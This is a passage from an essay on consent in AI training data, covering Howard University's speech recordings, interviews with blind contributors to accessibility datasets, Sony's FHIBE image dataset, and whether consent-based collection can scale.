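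Washington told the newspaper that researchers were also using the recordings to study how to distinguish real voices from deepfakes. Many speakers would probably welcome this, but it's a different purpose from speech recognition, and the consent form would need to cover it. Howard, at least, risks losing the speakers' trust if it interprets the form too broadly.

*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on automatic speech recognition (ASR), found that researchers were collecting more representative data but had done much less to let communities consent or take part in decisions. The Howard project addresses some of this criticism by giving control to a Black institution. It would address more if speakers elected some of the people who decide on licences.

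### Asking blind people about their own photographs

Sony and Howard asked people for consent before they contributed to a dataset. The Maryland researchers instead let people collect some data, talked with them about the risks, and only then asked whether they wanted to share it. In *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri (2023) interviewed 13 blind people about contributing to accessibility datasets, collections of data from disabled people that are often used to build tools for them.

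The participants first tried smartglasses at home, using a program that learns to recognise an object from photographs the wearer takes and labels. Each person taught it six objects: three bags of snacks that felt almost identical, and three things they chose themselves, such as a videotape or a cup. They took an average of 222 photographs each. Usually within a week, they discussed what might happen if these photographs went into a public dataset. The researchers then emailed them to ask for a decision, and offered a further session on designing a tool that would let blind people review their own pictures. Participants earned $15 an hour.

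A person who has just photographed her kitchen understands what she would be sharing better than someone reading a consent form in advance. But a blind person may not know that a prescription label is visible in the photograph. Six participants wanted the researchers to check the photographs and remove anything personal, so their consent would depend on how carefully the researchers checked.

Ten of the 13 people thought of benefits without prompting, most often better object recognition. When the researchers suggested that the photographs might help build a robot that fetches things for anyone, 11 were more willing to share. Only four thought of a risk unprompted, and three of them worried about secondary use, such as companies targeting blind people with advertisements.

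The interviewers then described possible harms. One was that readers might identify a participant from their age, sex and guide dog, and ten participants had little or no concern about this. Another was that someone might build software to detect whether a blind person had taken a picture, and 11 were not very worried. One man said he could accept people knowing that he had photographed potato chips "as long as they don't take my credit cards or anything". Others sounded resigned, including one who said of online privacy that "we either got numb or gave up".

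Participants' willingness to share depended heavily on the picture and the recipient. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median comfort with letting anyone download photographs was 6 for food but 3 for medication. When asked which organisations could share their data, they gave public universities and disability organisations a median of 6, large technology companies 4 and small start-ups 3. Almost all already used apps that describe pictures for blind people, including some made by the companies they distrusted. They may have accepted this because they needed the help, so using an app is poor evidence that someone would give its maker photographs for other purposes.

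Participants also wanted to know why researchers needed certain facts about them. Several did not see how their race, gender or height could help a program recognise a can of soup. Their doubts were reasonable, but researchers need some of these details to check whether software works equally well for different groups, which is why Sony collected them. Explaining this might have persuaded some participants, but others would still have objected. Two kept their age, gender and education out of the published paper.

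Nine participants wanted to restrict what others could do with the photographs, for example to research only. One of them saw a drawback, because developers with a product ready to sell would have to collect everything again. Some participants also wanted to hear later what people had built with their data. Ordinary consent forms don't provide for this, and Kamikubo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to keep in touch with contributors for years. Sony can contact the users of its dataset, and could use a similar contact list to send news to the people in it.

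The participants had unusual influence, because the team wanted their views before deciding how to release the photographs. They could still only respond to a project that the researchers had designed to produce a public AI dataset. The paper does not report how many finally agreed to share. Some of the 13 may have taken part in earlier studies at the university, which would make them more trusting than most people. A few participants with experience in computing or security were more negative about sharing, and a larger group might include more people like them.

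### Whether consent can supply enough data

Large models learn from far more data than any of these projects collected. Sony paid its vendors about $30 for each image it could publish. At that price, a million photographs, as many as IBM took from Flickr, would cost $30 million. IBM could have afforded this, but most universities could not. The 12.8 billion images listed in CommonPool would cost more than $380 billion. Later projects could spend less by copying Sony's forms and procedures, but Xiang and colleagues accept that nobody has yet worked out how to collect images ethically at the scale training requires.

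The objection that datasets built with consent are too small is weakest for testing. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to show that programs that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they struggled with grey or white facial hair. They also found that face-matching programs were less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns, and traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. FHIBE is small, but its detailed labels mean a developer could respond by making the program cope better with changes of hairstyle, without collecting more women's faces.

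A modest amount of data can also improve an existing system. Howard's 600 hours are far fewer than the 680,000 used to train Whisper, but Google already has systems that understand English and only needs to improve them for one group of speakers. Te Hiku trained its first model with less than 400 hours.

Speech projects can also grow much larger by working with local organisations. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, mentions African Next Voices, a project led by institutions in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria that aims to collect tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 African languages. A separate fund helped more than 170 new language communities join Common Voice, more than doubling the number taking part. These projects show that people will contribute speech in large quantities, but not whether the speakers understood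 what companies might do with it. That depends on the terms each project offered.

For general models, however, the objection is still strong. The programs that Xiang and colleagues tested on FHIBE included two face matchers trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset Microsoft had withdrawn. Sony had permission from the people in FHIBE, but the people whose faces were used to train the matchers had given none. Similarly, speakers who agree to help Google improve a system have no influence over the data it was already trained on.

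Not every developer can defend scraping on the grounds that consent is too expensive. A company that makes a phone unlock with its owner's face could pay for its training images, even if the maker of a general image generator could not. A developer that cannot pay still has to justify taking pictures without asking, and the high price of consent does not give it a right to them.

### Consent as cover for other practices

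A company could also pay for a small dataset, advertise how carefully it treated the people in it, and train its products on pictures or voices that nobody agreed to provide. Neither Sony's nor Google's project shows that this was the motive, but they don't rule it out. Xiang and colleagues tested public models on FHIBE, including OpenAI's CLIP, which links images to text, so the results do not show how well Sony's own products treat different groups. Google gained a good deal of favourable publicity from its partnership with Howard, which it announced four years after the reports about its contractor in Atlanta.

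Chase Howard, a first-year student at Howard University, told The Hilltop that people should press the organisations for "something tangible for students", including internships and a place in the meetings where such projects are planned. If the project produced only a better Google product and a press release, students would have received very little for lending the university's good name. He did not accuse Google of using the university as cover.

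The people in FHIBE were paid and had the right to withdraw, regardless of what Sony hoped to gain from the publicity. A company interested only in its image would have had little reason to publish that a fifth of its pictures came with faulty forms. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets, only one of which included information about its cost. Other teams can use Sony's cost figures to plan a budget.

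Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents the dataset as an alternative to pictures scraped from the web. Before FHIBE's release, developers who wanted to check a program for bias often had to use scraped faces, rely on a limited dataset, or skip the test. Because FHIBE is free to use, companies can no longer say they had no lawful way to test their software on a varied group of people.

A dataset built with consent is most likely to help a company avoid scrutiny when the company cites it in response to questions about a product. Sony could remove much of the doubt about its products by publishing their results on FHIBE and the sources of their training images. Google could publish its error rates for African American English before and after it used the Howard recordings, so that the speakers could see whether their hour of talking had made any difference.
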